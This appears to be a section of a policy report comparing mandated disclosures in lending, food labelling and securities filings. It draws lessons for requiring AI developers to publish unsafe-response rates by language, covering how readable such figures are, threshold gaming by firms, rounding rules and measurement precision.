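Lenders can describe the same price in many ways. A payday loan, which is a small loan due on the borrower's next payday, typically costs about $15 for every $100 borrowed. That sounds cheaper than a credit card with a 16% interest rate, but the 16% covers a year and the $15 covers about two weeks. The Truth in Lending Act therefore makes lenders state an annual percentage rate (APR), which converts the cost of borrowing into a yearly percentage. For a 14-day payday loan, the calculation is:

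APR = ($15 ÷ $100) × (365 ÷ 14) ≈ 391%

Congress wanted lenders to quote prices in a standard way because it expected easier comparisons to strengthen competition between them, as Seira, Elizondo and Laguna-Müggenburg (2017) explain in *Are Information Disclosures Effective?* The law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) write in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that Congress debated the law for eight years, but they consider the law a failure.

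The APR can mislead when a lender earns much of its money from charges that the figure leaves out, because a card with a lower APR and higher fees could cost more overall. Credit card companies calculate interest by applying the APR to the average balance, then add fees for paying late or exceeding the credit limit. Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues found in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* that before 2010, American cardholders with credit scores below 660 paid fees worth 14.7% of their balances each year, on top of interest. The average APR across all cardholders was 16.5%. At that rate, someone in the low-score group with a $1,000 balance would have paid $165 in interest and $147 in fees, or about 31% of the balance a year.

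The APR also isn't enough to compare loans whose cost depends on what the borrower does later. One mortgage may have a lower rate but a penalty for early repayment, so whether it is cheaper depends on if the borrower refinances. An unsafe-response rate is also incomplete because it doesn't measure over-refusal.

### How well borrowers understood the forms

In *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures*, an FTC staff study, Lacko and Pappalardo (2007) tested 819 recent mortgage customers in 12 US locations. Half saw the forms lenders used at the time, and half saw a three-page form the researchers had designed from scratch, with the main costs on the first page. Both groups answered questions about two imaginary loans with the forms in front of them. People with the existing forms got 61% of the answers right, compared with 80% for people with the new one.

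The table shows the share of people who missed some of the important facts.

| Fact about the loan | Missed it with the existing forms | Missed it with the new form |
|---|---|---|
| Total up-front charges | 87% | 22% |
| Charges for optional credit insurance | 74% | 30% |
| Penalty for refinancing within two years | 68% | 44% |
| Which of two loans cost less | 37% | 24% |
| A large final payment | 30% | 30% |

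The new form helped most with complicated loans, and it helped borrowers with good and poor credit about equally. But just as many borrowers overlooked the large final payment, a mistake that could lead to the loss of their home. Nearly a quarter still couldn't tell which loan was cheaper, although making that comparison easy was one of the Act's main purposes.

The test also measured understanding under unusually good conditions, because someone had asked the participants to study the forms and was waiting for their answers. In separate interviews with 36 recent borrowers, some appeared to be learning about important terms of their own mortgages for the first time. Lacko and Pappalardo didn't test whether people with the new form would get cheaper loans.

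To make forms less confusing, Congress told a new consumer agency in 2010 to merge the overlapping federal mortgage disclosures into a single Loan Estimate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisiting Mortgage Loan Disclosures Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*.

The lesson for AI is to test a safety table on its intended readers before making it compulsory. A regulator could show two layouts of the table to a few hundred Swahili speakers and ask them which chatbot is safer for medical questions. If a third chose the wrong one, the table would need more work.

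### Payday loans: when a message changed behaviour

Bertrand and Morse (2011), in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, tested whether clearer information changes what people do as well as what they know. They worked with a large American payday lender in 2008. Staff at 77 shops in 11 states handed borrowers their cash in an envelope, and the researchers printed different messages on the envelopes on different days, chosen at random:

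- **The rate message** compared the typical APR on a payday loan, 443%, with 16% on a credit card and 18% on a car loan.
- **The dollar message** added up the fees on a $300 loan, which came to $45 after two weeks and $270 after three months. The same debt on a credit card would have cost $2.50 and $15.
- **The renewal message** showed how many times people typically renew a payday loan before paying it off.

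A control group got the lender's ordinary envelope. Staff asked 6,538 borrowers to take part, and 1,441 agreed. The researchers followed their borrowing from the same lender for about four months.

People in the control group took out a loan in 54% of the pay periods that followed. The dollar message lowered that share by 5.9 percentage points, or about 11%, with a margin of error of roughly 4.5 points either way, and reduced borrowing by $55 per pay period. The rate message lowered the share by 3.5 points, which could have been chance, though people who got it borrowed about $38 less per pay period. The difference between the two messages was too uncertain to prove that dollars work better than percentages.

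There is a plausible reason they might, however. In a phone survey of 185 participants, about half said they didn't know the APR on a payday loan. Many others said it was around 15% to 17%, apparently confusing the fee per $100 with the yearly rate. They had signed forms that disclosed the true APR. Many people also thought that borrowing $300 for three months would cost $45 to $51, which is the fee for a single pay period. The dollar message added up the fees for them.

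Some borrowers may have responded by going to a competitor, which the lender's records wouldn't show. The dollar message had an equally large effect at five shops with no competitor in their postal area, but only 66 participants used those shops. The experiment also couldn't show how lenders would react to a law. *Disclosure 2.5* (2013), a post on the credit and bankruptcy blog Credit Slips, pointed out that the experiment held the lender's behaviour fixed, which seriously limits what it can predict about a mandate.

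Texas provided a better test when, from January 2012, it made payday lenders give customers a sheet combining all three messages before each loan. Wang and Burke (2022), in *The effects of disclosure and enforcement on payday lending in Texas*, compared lending there with lending in other states and found that the rule reduced loan volume by 12% over its first six months. In an earlier version of the study, they reported that lenders didn't raise prices to make up for the lost business, and that borrowing fell in every demographic group examined.

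This is good evidence that a mandated disclosure can change consumers' behaviour, but Austin and Dallas got much larger effects by restricting the loans themselves. They capped each loan at 20% of the borrower's monthly income and made borrowers repay a quarter of the original sum at each renewal. Loan volume fell by 61% in Austin and 44% in Dallas. The cities' rules took legal effect in January 2012, but lenders ignored them until enforcement began in May and June.

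Less borrowing isn't always better. Someone who needs $300 to fix the car they drive to work may be right to take an expensive loan, and neither study shows how many borrowers ended up better off.

### Credit cards in Mexico: when a message did almost nothing

Seira and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with a Mexican bank in 2011. They chose 167,190 credit card accounts from the riskiest third of the bank's customers and mailed one of seven messages to almost half of the cardholders. These customers had good reason to read the messages. On average, they owed about two months' income and paid 44% a year in interest, and only 3% claimed to know their exact interest rate. An average customer could have saved about 1,800 pesos a year by moving the debt to the cheapest of Mexico's five largest banks.

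One message stated the customer's interest rate in very large type. The next month, customers who received it owed 35 pesos less than the control group, out of an average debt of about 17,400 pesos. This 0.2% difference could easily be due to chance. These customers were also no more likely to close their accounts or pay on time.

Another message told customers how many months it would take to clear their debt if they made only the minimum payment. It didn't reduce debt either, and it seems to have made late payment more common among customers who already owed a lot or regularly paid interest. Some may have given up when they saw how long they would be paying.

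Messages without precise figures did slightly better. A warning that people tend to be overconfident about paying off debt lowered balances by about 0.7%. A thermometer graphic that labelled customers high-risk compared with similar people reduced late payment by 1.5 percentage points, or about 8%. But the bank also sent a congratulatory version to relatively low-risk customers, and late payment in that group rose by 1.4 points. All the effects disappeared within a couple of months.

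The second thermometer suggests a risk with per-language safety metrics for AI. If a developer told Hindi speakers that its chatbot was safer in Hindi than in most languages, some might check its medical advice less carefully, even if the advice was still often wrong.

It isn't clear why the payday message worked and the Mexican interest rate message didn't. Payday borrowers decide whether to borrow again every few weeks, so they could soon act on the information. The Mexican customers already had large debts, and learning the interest rate didn't give them the money to repay. The payday message was also in dollars, while the Mexican one was a percentage. Chatbot users are in some ways more like payday borrowers, since they choose again each time they type a question.

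### Fee limits and a disclosure in the same law

The US CARD Act of 2009 used both disclosure and direct regulation, which allows a rare comparison of the two. From 2010, banks could charge a fee for exceeding the credit limit only if the customer had agreed to such fees in advance, and most late fees fell from about $40 to $25. The law also made banks print on each monthly statement how long the customer would take to clear the balance by making minimum payments, and how much they would have to pay each month to clear it in three years.

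Agarwal and colleagues studied 160 million accounts at the eight largest American banks. They compared consumer cards, which the law covered, with small business cards, which it didn't. The limits on fees saved consumers about $11.9 billion a year, or 1.6% of their average balances. People with credit scores below 660 saved the most, at 5.3% of their balances.

The disclosure had a much smaller effect. The share of accounts paying roughly the three-year amount rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3%. The researchers estimate that this saved consumers at most $57 million a year in interest, so the fee limits saved about 200 times as much.

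Banks might have recovered some of the lost fees by raising interest rates. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign of this, but they couldn't rule out that banks recovered up to 61% of the fees. Even at 61%, the fee limits would have saved $4.6 billion a year, about 80 times as much as the disclosure. This comparison somewhat understates what disclosure can do, because many people who banked online never opened the statements that carried the new information. A better design might have reached more of them, but it would have had to be vastly more effective to save as much as the fee limits.

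AI law could set a maximum unsafe-response rate in each language instead of requiring a table, but safety is much harder to regulate than fees. Anyone can check whether a bank charged $25 or $40. Whether a model exceeded a limit on unsafe answers in Amharic would depend on the choice of prompts and the accuracy of the graders, and a developer near the limit would have every reason to dispute both. Publishing figures for a few years might be the best way to find out whether they are good enough to support a legal limit.

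### The case that mandated disclosure always fails

Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that disclosure is itself a flawed method. It can work only if lawmakers choose the right information, firms present it properly, and people read it, understand it and use it to make a better decision. Failure at any step makes the disclosure useless, and they think failure is normal at every step.

They report that one software company hid an offer of $1,000 in its licence agreement, and nobody claimed the money until four months and 3,000 downloads later. They cite a study in which only about one online shopper in 1,000 looked at a seller's contract terms, typically for less than half a minute. Each added disclosure also leaves readers less attention for the rest. *TMI?*, Bubb's (2015) review of their later book, repeats their count of 49 disclosure documents at a typical mortgage closing.

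Ben-Shahar and Schneider say the Truth in Lending Act made people more aware of APRs but left them confused about what APRs mean. They also worry that lawmakers choose disclosure because it is cheap and uncontroversial, and neglect rules that would work better. In a 2014 summary of their book *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar concluded that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

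The lending studies only partly support this argument. The Mexican experiment and the CARD Act's repayment disclosure fit it well, since millions of people got accurate information about their own money and barely reacted. The payday results don't fit it, because thousands of Texans took out fewer loans after getting a disclosure sheet, and lenders didn't find a way around it. The new mortgage form also shows that better design can greatly improve understanding, though Ben-Shahar and Schneider could fairly reply that someone with 49 documents to sign won't study any of them as carefully as a person taking a test.

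Disclosure also did not displace stronger rules in these cases. Congress put the fee limits and the repayment disclosure in the same law. Austin and Dallas restricted payday loans because local officials thought the state's rules were too weak. Disclosure may still have replaced better regulation elsewhere.

Bubb accepts much of the criticism but rejects the conclusion. He thinks disclosures often fail because they are designed to prepare people for a long, careful decision that most never make. A disclosure can instead prompt a quick, intuitive reaction, as the dollar message on the payday envelope did. He would test each disclosure and keep the ones that work. Testing each one seems right, given how much results varied between two fairly similar messages about the cost of debt.

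Eric Orts, a Wharton School professor, offers another defence in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*. He grants that consumer loan disclosures often fall short, but argues that having to report information can make a firm examine and improve its own conduct, which would be a supply-side response.

There is only modest evidence that mandatory disclosure helps borrowers. One study that Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite found no measurable improvement in interest rates after a 1988 law required credit card companies to disclose more. Seira and colleagues describe a more encouraging study. After the US government relaxed enforcement of the Truth in Lending Act for finance companies in 1981, borrowers who tended to underestimate interest rates paid more for loans from those companies than for loans from banks, where enforcement stayed stricter. Enforced disclosure may therefore have protected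 some of the borrowers worst at judging prices, even though it didn't lower the average price.

### What a chatbot user could do with the figure

Suppose every available chatbot gives dangerous medical advice more often in Amharic than in English, and a law makes the developers publish the figures. An Amharic speaker would have no safer product to switch to, but the figures could still help. Someone who reads English well could ask medical questions in English. Others could check doses with a pharmacist, or use the chatbot for letters and homework but not for medicine.

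Having an alternative at hand seems to matter. In Mexico, the interest rate message had no effect overall, but it reduced debt by about 525 pesos, or 3%, in the first month among customers who already had a card from another bank. This was one of several subgroups tested, so the result could be a fluke. If it is real, people responded when they could act immediately, but not when they first had to apply for a new card. An Amharic speaker who knows little English has worse alternatives than either group.

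A published unsafe-response rate would also be easy to misread. The test consists of harmful requests, such as how to commit fraud, so the rate is a poor guide to how safely a model answers an ordinary question about a child's fever. If a model gives unsafe answers to 10% of the test prompts in Amharic, a user might think that one in ten of all its Amharic answers is dangerous. Payday borrowers similarly mistook a two-week fee for a yearly rate. To inform users, a developer would have to test ordinary medical questions and explain the result in plain words.

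The explanation would have to be in Amharic and appear when the user asks about medicine. A table in an English system card wouldn't help someone who doesn't read English. A short notice could state that the chatbot makes more mistakes about medicines in Amharic than in English, and that the user should check any dose with a pharmacist. In the payday experiment, the dollar message worked least well on borrowers with college degrees, which gives some reason to think that people with little education would be able to use such a notice.

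Even a good notice would probably leave most behaviour unchanged. About nine-tenths of payday borrowing continued after the dollar message and after the Texas law. Some people who heeded the notice would also be worse off, because an imperfect chatbot may be better than nothing for a person with no doctor or pharmacist nearby.

Users who stopped using the chatbot would put little pressure on the developer to improve it. Payday lenders lost revenue when Texans borrowed less, but a developer loses almost nothing when an Amharic speaker stops using a free chatbot, and it saves the cost of running the model for that person.

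## Calorie, trans fat and warning labels on food

The lending studies mostly measured how borrowers responded to a disclosed figure. Researchers can also measure how food companies respond to labeling laws, by comparing a product's contents before and after a law takes effect. If a company improves a food to avoid an embarrassing label, everyone who eats it benefits, including the many people who ignore disclosures. A mandate for AI would probably also have to work by getting developers to improve their models.

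### Calories on menus

American restaurant chains with at least 20 locations have had to show calories on their menus since May 2018. England has required the same of large food businesses since April 2022.

*Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol* (Clarke, Pechey and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health research. Of these, 18 were randomised trials and 16 took place in real restaurants, cafeterias or supermarkets. Labels led people to choose 11 fewer calories in a typical 600-calorie meal, a reduction of 1.8%. The reviewers have high confidence in this small effect and think it could matter for public health if labels were widespread. The reduction in what people ate looked larger, at 35 calories, but the reviewers have little confidence in that figure because most of the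 studies behind it were short laboratory experiments.

Results from England's law are weaker still. *Evaluating the association between the introduction of mandatory calorie labelling and energy* surveyed 6,578 customers at 330 outlets, some before the law and some after. Customers surveyed afterwards were much more likely to notice the labels, and they underestimated their meals by about 61 fewer calories. But the survey found no evidence that they bought fewer calories. The estimated change was an increase of 11, with a margin of error from a decrease of 27 to an increase of 50, so the survey can't rule out an effect as small as the one Cochrane found. *Changes in out-of-home food purchasing following the introduction of England's calorie labelling* used the purchases of about 7,500 people and also found no evidence of an overall change.

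Grummon, Petimar and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Calorie Content of Menu Items at Large Chain Restaurants*, followed 59 American chains from 2012 to 2019. Dishes that stayed on the menu throughout had about as many calories after calorie labelling as before. New dishes had 113 fewer calories, or about 25% less, than new dishes in earlier years. When the researchers counted only dishes that lasted at least a year, the difference was 62 calories and could have been due to chance. Average calories across whole menus didn't change.

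*Changes in energy content of menu items at out-of-home food outlets* (Essman, Burgoine and colleagues, 2025) found that the average item at 78 chains in England fell from 445 calories to 436. The chains did this by dropping some higher-calorie dishes and adding ones with slightly fewer calories, not by changing recipes. Burgers averaged 103 fewer calories, while sandwiches averaged 88 more. The study counted every item equally, so it can't show whether the lower-calorie dishes sold well. Neither menu study had a comparison group of restaurants without labels, so even these small changes may have had other causes.

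### Trans fat and the label that rounded down to zero

Producers responded much more strongly to a label for trans fat. Most trans fat in processed food came from partially hydrogenated oils, which are vegetable oils turned into solid fats for baking and frying. Trans fat raises "bad" cholesterol and the risk of heart disease. In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered producers to list it on packaged food from January 2006.

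*Trends in Trans Fatty Acids Reformulations of US Supermarket and Brand-Name Foods* (Otite, Jacobson and colleagues, 2013) tracked 270 products that contained at least half a gram of trans fat per serving in 2007. By 2011 producers had reduced the trans fat in 178 of them, and the average across all 270 had fallen from 1.9 grams to 0.9. The study probably understates the response, because it began a year after the label became compulsory and missed products that firms had already changed. Saturated fat also fell slightly in the products that cut trans fat in the last year of the study, so producers don't seem to have simply swapped one harmful fat for another.

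Americans also ate less trans fat. According to a 2015 FDA order in the Federal Register, the agency's estimate of average intake from partially hydrogenated oils fell from 4.6 grams a day when it wrote the label rule to 1.3 grams in 2010. Restrepo (2020), in *Intake of trans-fats among US youth declined from 1999–2000 to 2009–2010*, found that trans fat in the blood of American children and teenagers fell by 62% over that decade.

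The whole decline can't be credited to the label. Evidence of the harm was growing, and some local governments restricted the oils in restaurants during the same years. In Restrepo's data, levels of a trans fat that occurs naturally in milk and meat fell almost as much as levels of the one most common in the oils, so something besides new recipes may have contributed.

The rule also had a serious flaw. Below 5 grams, producers had to round to the nearest half gram, and anything under half a gram per serving appeared as "0 g", as FDA's *Small Entity Compliance Guide* (2003) explains. HealthDay's *Trans Fat on Food Labels* (2006) warned in the month the rule took effect that several servings of such food could add up to a gram or two. The amounts below are invented, but all of them were legal:

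| Food eaten in one day | Servings | Trans fat per serving | Total on the labels | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doughnut | 1 | 0.30 g | 0 g | 0.3 g |
| Crackers | 2 | 0.40 g | 0 g | 0.8 g |
| Cookies | 2 | 0.45 g | 0 g | 0.9 g |
| **Whole day** | **5** | | **0 g** | **2.0 g** |

The FDA estimated that the average American ate 1 gram of trans fat a day from these oils in 2012. This person would eat twice that, though every packet showed zero. The only clue would be the words "partially hydrogenated" in the ingredient list.

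Many producers stopped reducing trans fat once their labels could show 0 grams. Otite and colleagues found that 146 products had fallen below half a gram of trans fat by 2011, but half of those still contained partially hydrogenated oil. *Prevalence of Partially Hydrogenated Oils in US Packaged Foods, 2012* (Clapp, Curtis and colleagues, 2014) examined 4,340 top-selling foods and found the oil in 9% of them. Of the foods that contained it, 84% had labels showing 0 grams of trans fat.

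Progress also slowed. Average trans fat in the 270 products fell by 30% in the first year of the study and by only 3% in the last. Some firms had almost eliminated it, while others had barely reduced it. All 18 potato products were below half a gram by 2008, but popcorn still averaged 3.8 grams in 2011, down from 4.5.

In 2015 the FDA decided that experts no longer generally recognised partially hydrogenated oils as safe. It gave manufacturers until June 2018 to stop using them for most purposes, and its *Trans Fat* page gives January 2021 as the final date for products already in distribution. The ban applied even to producers that hadn't removed trans fat in response to labelling. The trans fat in margarines and spreads had fallen by only 19% between 2007 and 2011. *Nutrient comparisons of margarine/margarine-like products, butter blend products and butter* (Weber, Harnack and colleagues,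 2022) examined 83 margarines and butter blends on sale in 2020 and found little or no trans fat in any of them. The ban also removed the oils from foods whose labels already showed zero trans fat, and from restaurant meals, which the packaged-food label didn't cover.

The label may have made the ban easier to pass. By 2012, every category that Clapp and colleagues checked included products made without the oil, which undercut any claim that the food industry needed it. A per-language mandate could similarly make it easier to pass a legal limit on unsafe AI responses. If two developers published low unsafe-response rates in Swahili, a third would find it hard to argue that the limit was impossible to meet.

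A mandate would also need a better rounding rule. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to 0.4% of medical questions in Swahili, and the law lets its developer report that as 0%. A person who asked 50 such questions would have about an 18% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer, if each question carried the same independent risk.

### Chile's warnings on the front of the packet

Since June 2016, Chilean producers have had to put a warning on the front of any processed, packaged food that exceeds a limit for sugar, calories, sodium or saturated fat. At first the limits for solid food included 22.5 grams of sugar and 350 calories per 100 grams, and Chile tightened them in 2018 and 2019. The law also banned schools from selling foods with warnings and firms from advertising them to children under 14, so producers had reasons to avoid a warning besides the fear of losing shoppers.

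*Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and Otero, 2023) studied breakfast cereals under the first set of limits, using the purchases of 524,000 regular customers of Walmart, Chile's largest food retailer. After the law, sales of cereals with a warning fell by 26% relative to cereals without one.

How far sales fell depended on what people had believed before. The researchers asked 1,500 people in Argentina, where the cereals had no warnings, to guess how much sugar and how many calories each cereal contained. They ranked the cereals fairly well by sugar but badly by calories. Cereals that people wrongly thought were low in calories lost about 40% of their sales relative to cereals without a warning, and the loss lasted. Sales of cereals that people already knew were high in calories dipped but recovered within about six months.

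This is encouraging for a per-language safety metric, since most users would learn something new from it. But the warning was also on the packet and required no arithmetic, unlike a table in a system card.

Producers changed their recipes too. In 2016, 55 cereals were over the calorie limit, and by 2018 producers had brought 13 of them below it. Weighted by earlier sales revenue, the average cereal's sugar content fell from 21.5 to 19.1 grams per 100 grams, and its calories fell from 384 to 373.

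Barahona and colleagues then built a model of the market to separate the shoppers' response from the producers'. If producers had done nothing, shoppers' choices alone would have cut the sugar people got from cereal by 6.8% and the calories by 0.6%. The researchers valued the benefit, accounting for health, price and taste, at $0.27 per shopper a year. When producers could also change prices and recipes, the benefit rose 70%, to $0.46, even though the new recipes made some cereals more expensive. These sums are small, but they cover only cereal. *Food Labeling Policies*, by Barahona, Otero and Otero Ruiz-Tagle, looked at a wider range of foods and found that Chileans cut their sugar intake by 9% and calorie intake by 6%.

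### Why so many cereals stopped just below the limit

Of the 13 cereals that dropped below the calorie limit, eight stopped right at it, a pattern economists call bunching. This looks like gaming, because a cereal with 351 calories per 100 grams gets a warning and one with 349 doesn't, although the two are equally healthy. Producers evidently aimed for the legal limit rather than the healthiest recipe they could sell.

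But a cereal has to lose sugar or calories to get under a limit. On average, cereals that ended up just below the sugar limit had lost 8.2 grams of sugar per 100 grams, and those just below the calorie limit had lost 25 calories. In a 30-gram bowl, that is about 2.5 grams less sugar or 7 fewer calories. The gain is small, but people get it even if they don't read the label.

Bunching can mislead people who do read the label. As producers cut the sugar in more cereals to just under the limit, the average sugar content of cereals without a warning rose. Interviews suggested that shoppers hadn't realised this. In the model, this cancelled out the benefit of the lower-sugar recipes, so the extra gain from producers' changes came from calories, not sugar.

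A limit also does little to change products far above it. Cereals that started close to the limit were more likely to fall below it, and 42 of the 55 high-calorie cereals stayed above it. American trans fat data show a similar pattern. Products that still had at least half a gram per serving in 2011 averaged 1.9 grams, the same as the whole group four years earlier, so there is little sign that producers made partial cuts when they couldn't get below half a gram.

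Suppose a law required a warning wherever a model's unsafe-response rate in a language exceeded 5%. A developer with a rate of 7% in Hindi would have a good reason to cut it to 4.9%, and doing so would make Hindi speakers a little safer. A developer with a rate of 40% in Amharic might do nothing, because even halving it wouldn't remove the warning. Publishing the actual rate beside the warning would give that developer some credit for getting to 20%.

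The regulator could also set a stricter limit. In the model of the cereal market, the best sugar limit was 16.5 grams if producers never changed their recipes. When the model allowed for new recipes, the best limit was 8.5 grams, which produced 20% more benefit. Shoppers would learn less from such a strict limit about how existing cereals differ, but it would push producers to cut more sugar.

### Would AI developers respond like food producers?

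Producers of packaged food had a simple, visible threshold to aim for. A trans fat label could show zero, and a Chilean cereal could lose its warning. Menus showed only a calorie count for each dish, so cutting 30 calories from a 900-calorie burger would have brought a restaurant little benefit. This may be partly why restaurants didn't change their existing dishes.

An unsafe-response rate is more like a calorie count unless the law adds a threshold, and a threshold requires precise measurement. With a limit of 5% and a test of 140 prompts, a model with a true rate of 6% would have roughly a 40% chance of passing. A test of 2,200 prompts would have a margin of error of about 0.9 points, enough to catch most models well over the limit.

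Producers could also replace partially hydrogenated oils cheaply with other oils. Chilean cereals that moved to just below a limit cost more to make, by an estimated 4.4% of the average cereal's price. The follow-up study found that bunching varied a lot between types of food, which fits the idea that some recipes are cheaper to change than others. To cut a burger's calories, a restaurant usually has to make it smaller or change how it tastes.

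The cost of fixing an AI model depends on what is wrong with it. Some repairs, such as the recalibration that Aziz and colleagues did with 64 examples per language, look as cheap as switching oils to remove trans fat from food. Testing is also affordable, at least for a large developer.

Fixing a model's poor understanding of a language costs much more than fixing its weak refusals, because it takes new pre-training text and native-speaking staff to check the results. Developers would therefore probably fix weak refusals well before weak understanding. They would also have to test each new model and often repair it, whereas a cereal maker changes a recipe once.

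Shoppers who saw a warning on a food could choose a competing product from the same shelf. In the Chilean study, 39 of the 94 cereals had no warning. Chatbot users can switch just as easily if a safer model exists in their language, and one probably does for several widely spoken languages. The threat of losing customers is serious for a developer when those customers pay, as a Kenyan bank would. If every model is weak in a language, developers don't have to fear losing customers to a safer one.

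A laboratory can measure the trans fat, sugar and calories in a cracker and get almost the same answer as the producer. An unsafe-response rate, however, depends on the prompts and the graders, so an AI developer could dispute a bad figure, or lower it without making anyone safer, much more easily than a cracker company could.

The food cases are better evidence for the first two conditions than for the last two. All three labels covered quantities that laboratories can measure, in markets with plenty of competition, so they aren't evidence of how firms behave when measurement or competition is missing. The labels also differed in other ways, since trans fat was a single ingredient with a terrible reputation, while calories are in almost everything people eat.

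A compulsory notice that nobody has tested a chatbot's safety in the user's language would meet these conditions better than a safety rate. The notice would be either present or absent, like a Chilean warning, and a regulator could check the test records without deciding what counts as unsafe in Amharic. A developer could remove the notice by paying for a test, and a rival that had already done so could advertise the fact. Developers would probably do only the minimum the law required here too, so the regulator would have to set the smallest number of prompts a test could use. Even with 140 prompts, a developer could learn whether its model fails 5% of the time in Amharic or 40%, which many developers may not know today.

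## Securities filings and the people who read them

Unlike food labels, which are written for every shopper, the reports that American companies listed on a stock exchange must file are long and technical, and few people read them. Supporters argue that a few expert readers can keep a company honest for everyone else. Most chatbot users will never look at a safety table either, so the case for mandatory per-language metrics depends partly on whether that argument is right.

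### How a few readers could protect everyone

The Securities Act of 1933 requires a company to publish information about its business and finances before it sells new shares to the public. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires companies to keep reporting while their shares trade. Today they file an annual report (Form 10-K), quarterly reports (10-Q) and a short report after certain important events (8-K). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, publishes the filings on EDGAR, a public website.

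Congress chose to require disclosure rather than let federal officials judge whether a share was a fair investment. The SEC commissioner Sommer (1973) recounted that choice in *Required Disclosure in the Stock Market*, a speech defending the system. An AI mandate with no minimum score would also rely on disclosure. Even in the 1930s, William O. Douglas, later the SEC's chairman, objected that the people who most needed guidance either couldn't understand the documents or wouldn't care about them.

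The usual reply is that ordinary investors benefit from filings they never read, because professionals' trades change the share price. Suppose a fund manager learns from an annual report that a company owes far more than people thought, and sells its shares. If enough professionals do the same, the price drops from $50 to $40, and a dentist who buys the next day pays $40. The company's managers also lose money, because they often own shares, and raising money becomes more expensive for the company, so they have a reason to avoid the problem in the first place.

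### Whether investors gained from the laws

Stigler (1964), in *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets*, compared large new share issues from before and after the 1933 Act. He divided each share's price by the movement of the whole market, so a share that rose 20% while the market rose 50% would score 80 (120 ÷ 150). These are the average scores as he first published them:

| Years after issue | Shares issued 1923–28 | Shares issued 1949–55 |
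|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.9 | 81.6 |
| 2 | 65.1 | 73.3 |
| 3 | 56.2 | 72.6 |
| 4 | 52.8 | 71.9 |
| 5 | 58.5 | 69.6 |

New shares were a bad buy in both periods. Those from the later period did better from the second year on, but the difference was statistically significant only in the third and fourth years, and Stigler attributed much of it to the shares issued in 1928, just before the Depression. He doubted that the SEC had saved buyers of new shares a single dollar once its costs were counted.

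The two groups are more than 20 years apart, with a depression and a world war between them, so much besides the law had changed. Seligman, a historian of the SEC, adds that Stigler ignored dividends and didn't match shares by how strongly they respond to the market. Stigler's tables also contained many calculation errors. When two critics, Irwin Friend and Edward Herman, corrected them, the later shares did better on average in all five years. Hilke, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, points out in *Early Mandatory Disclosure Regulations* that companies already had to disclose a good deal in the "before" period, prior to 1933.

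The spread of the scores in Stigler's data may matter more than the averages. One year after issue, their standard deviation was 43.7 in the 1920s and 23.9 in the 1950s. Two explanations for the drop could both be right. Stigler thought fewer young companies were selling shares, while Friend and Herman thought buyers had better information, so they had fewer surprises and were warier of risky shares.

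George Benston, an economist at the University of Rochester, made a better-controlled comparison in 1973. Before the 1934 Act, 38% of companies on the New York Stock Exchange didn't publish their sales, and the rest published them voluntarily. If the new information was valuable, the Act should have affected the share prices of the companies that hadn't published sales more than those of the companies that had. Benston found no measurable effect.

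Sommer complained that Benston had drawn broad conclusions from one exchange, one year and one type of report. He also argued that companies are more careful in their earlier announcements because their managers know they will have to file a full report and could be liable for it. Benston's comparison would miss that benefit if it reached both groups, since companies that already published their sales now faced penalties for false figures too. A later study, summarised in *The Information Content of Corporate Earnings* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020), found that the Act did make earnings reports more informative to investors.

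The strongest evidence of a benefit comes from 1964, when Congress extended the rules to large companies whose shares traded "over the counter", through dealers rather than on an exchange. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, found that shares in the companies most affected returned about 3.5% more than expected in the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply. From the time the law was proposed until it took effect, these shares gained 11.5% to 22.1% more than those of listed companies, which already had to report.

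Those are large gains, but other events could have helped the same companies over so long a period. Some of the gains may also have been a transfer from the companies' own insiders, who could no longer profit as easily at other shareholders' expense, though Congress probably wanted that transfer.

Greenstone and colleagues could make this comparison only because the law began covering some companies 30 years after others. If a legislature phased in an AI mandate, starting with randomly chosen developers or languages, researchers could find out much sooner whether it worked.

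### How many people read the filings

Loughran and McDonald (2017), in *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors*, counted requests in the SEC website's logs from 2003 to 2012. Investors requested the average listed company's annual report 28.4 times in total on the day of filing and the day after. The median company's report got nine requests on its filing day, according to a passage from the paper quoted by the investment site Advisor Perspectives (2018).

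The logs undercount readers because, as Li and Sun note in *Information Acquisition and Expected Returns*, people also get the same information from Bloomberg, Yahoo Finance and companies' own websites. In *The Determinants and Consequences of Information Acquisition via EDGAR*, Drake, Roulstone and Thornock (2015) found that the average user opened very few filings in a quarter, while a small group used EDGAR almost daily. If people in that small group trade on what they learn, nine requests may be enough to move a price.

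Requests for filings rose around restatements, in which a company corrects its earlier accounts, and after its shares had performed badly. A Telugu safety table might likewise go unread for two years, until a chatbot's advice injured somebody in Hyderabad. A reporter or a court would then want the old figures, so a law should require developers to keep them online.

A filing can also change a company's behaviour before anyone reads it. Sommer described how companies fixed internal problems before selling shares to the public, and how executives abandoned questionable deals with their own company because they would have had to disclose them. He had practised securities law, so he had probably seen this happen, but nobody can count the abandoned deals.

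His speech also discusses reporting by line of business, a close parallel to reporting by language. An overall profit can hide a failing division, much as a pooled safety rate can hide poor safety in one language. When the SEC proposed in 1969 that companies report results for each line of business, it heard that more and more were already doing so voluntarily, but it required the breakdown anyway. Of 70 companies in a later survey that gave the breakdown in their 10-K, only 45 also gave one in their annual report to shareholders, where it was optional, and only 33 of those were similar to the one in the filing. Anthropic's safety tables by language were also voluntary, and it dropped them from its main results within months.

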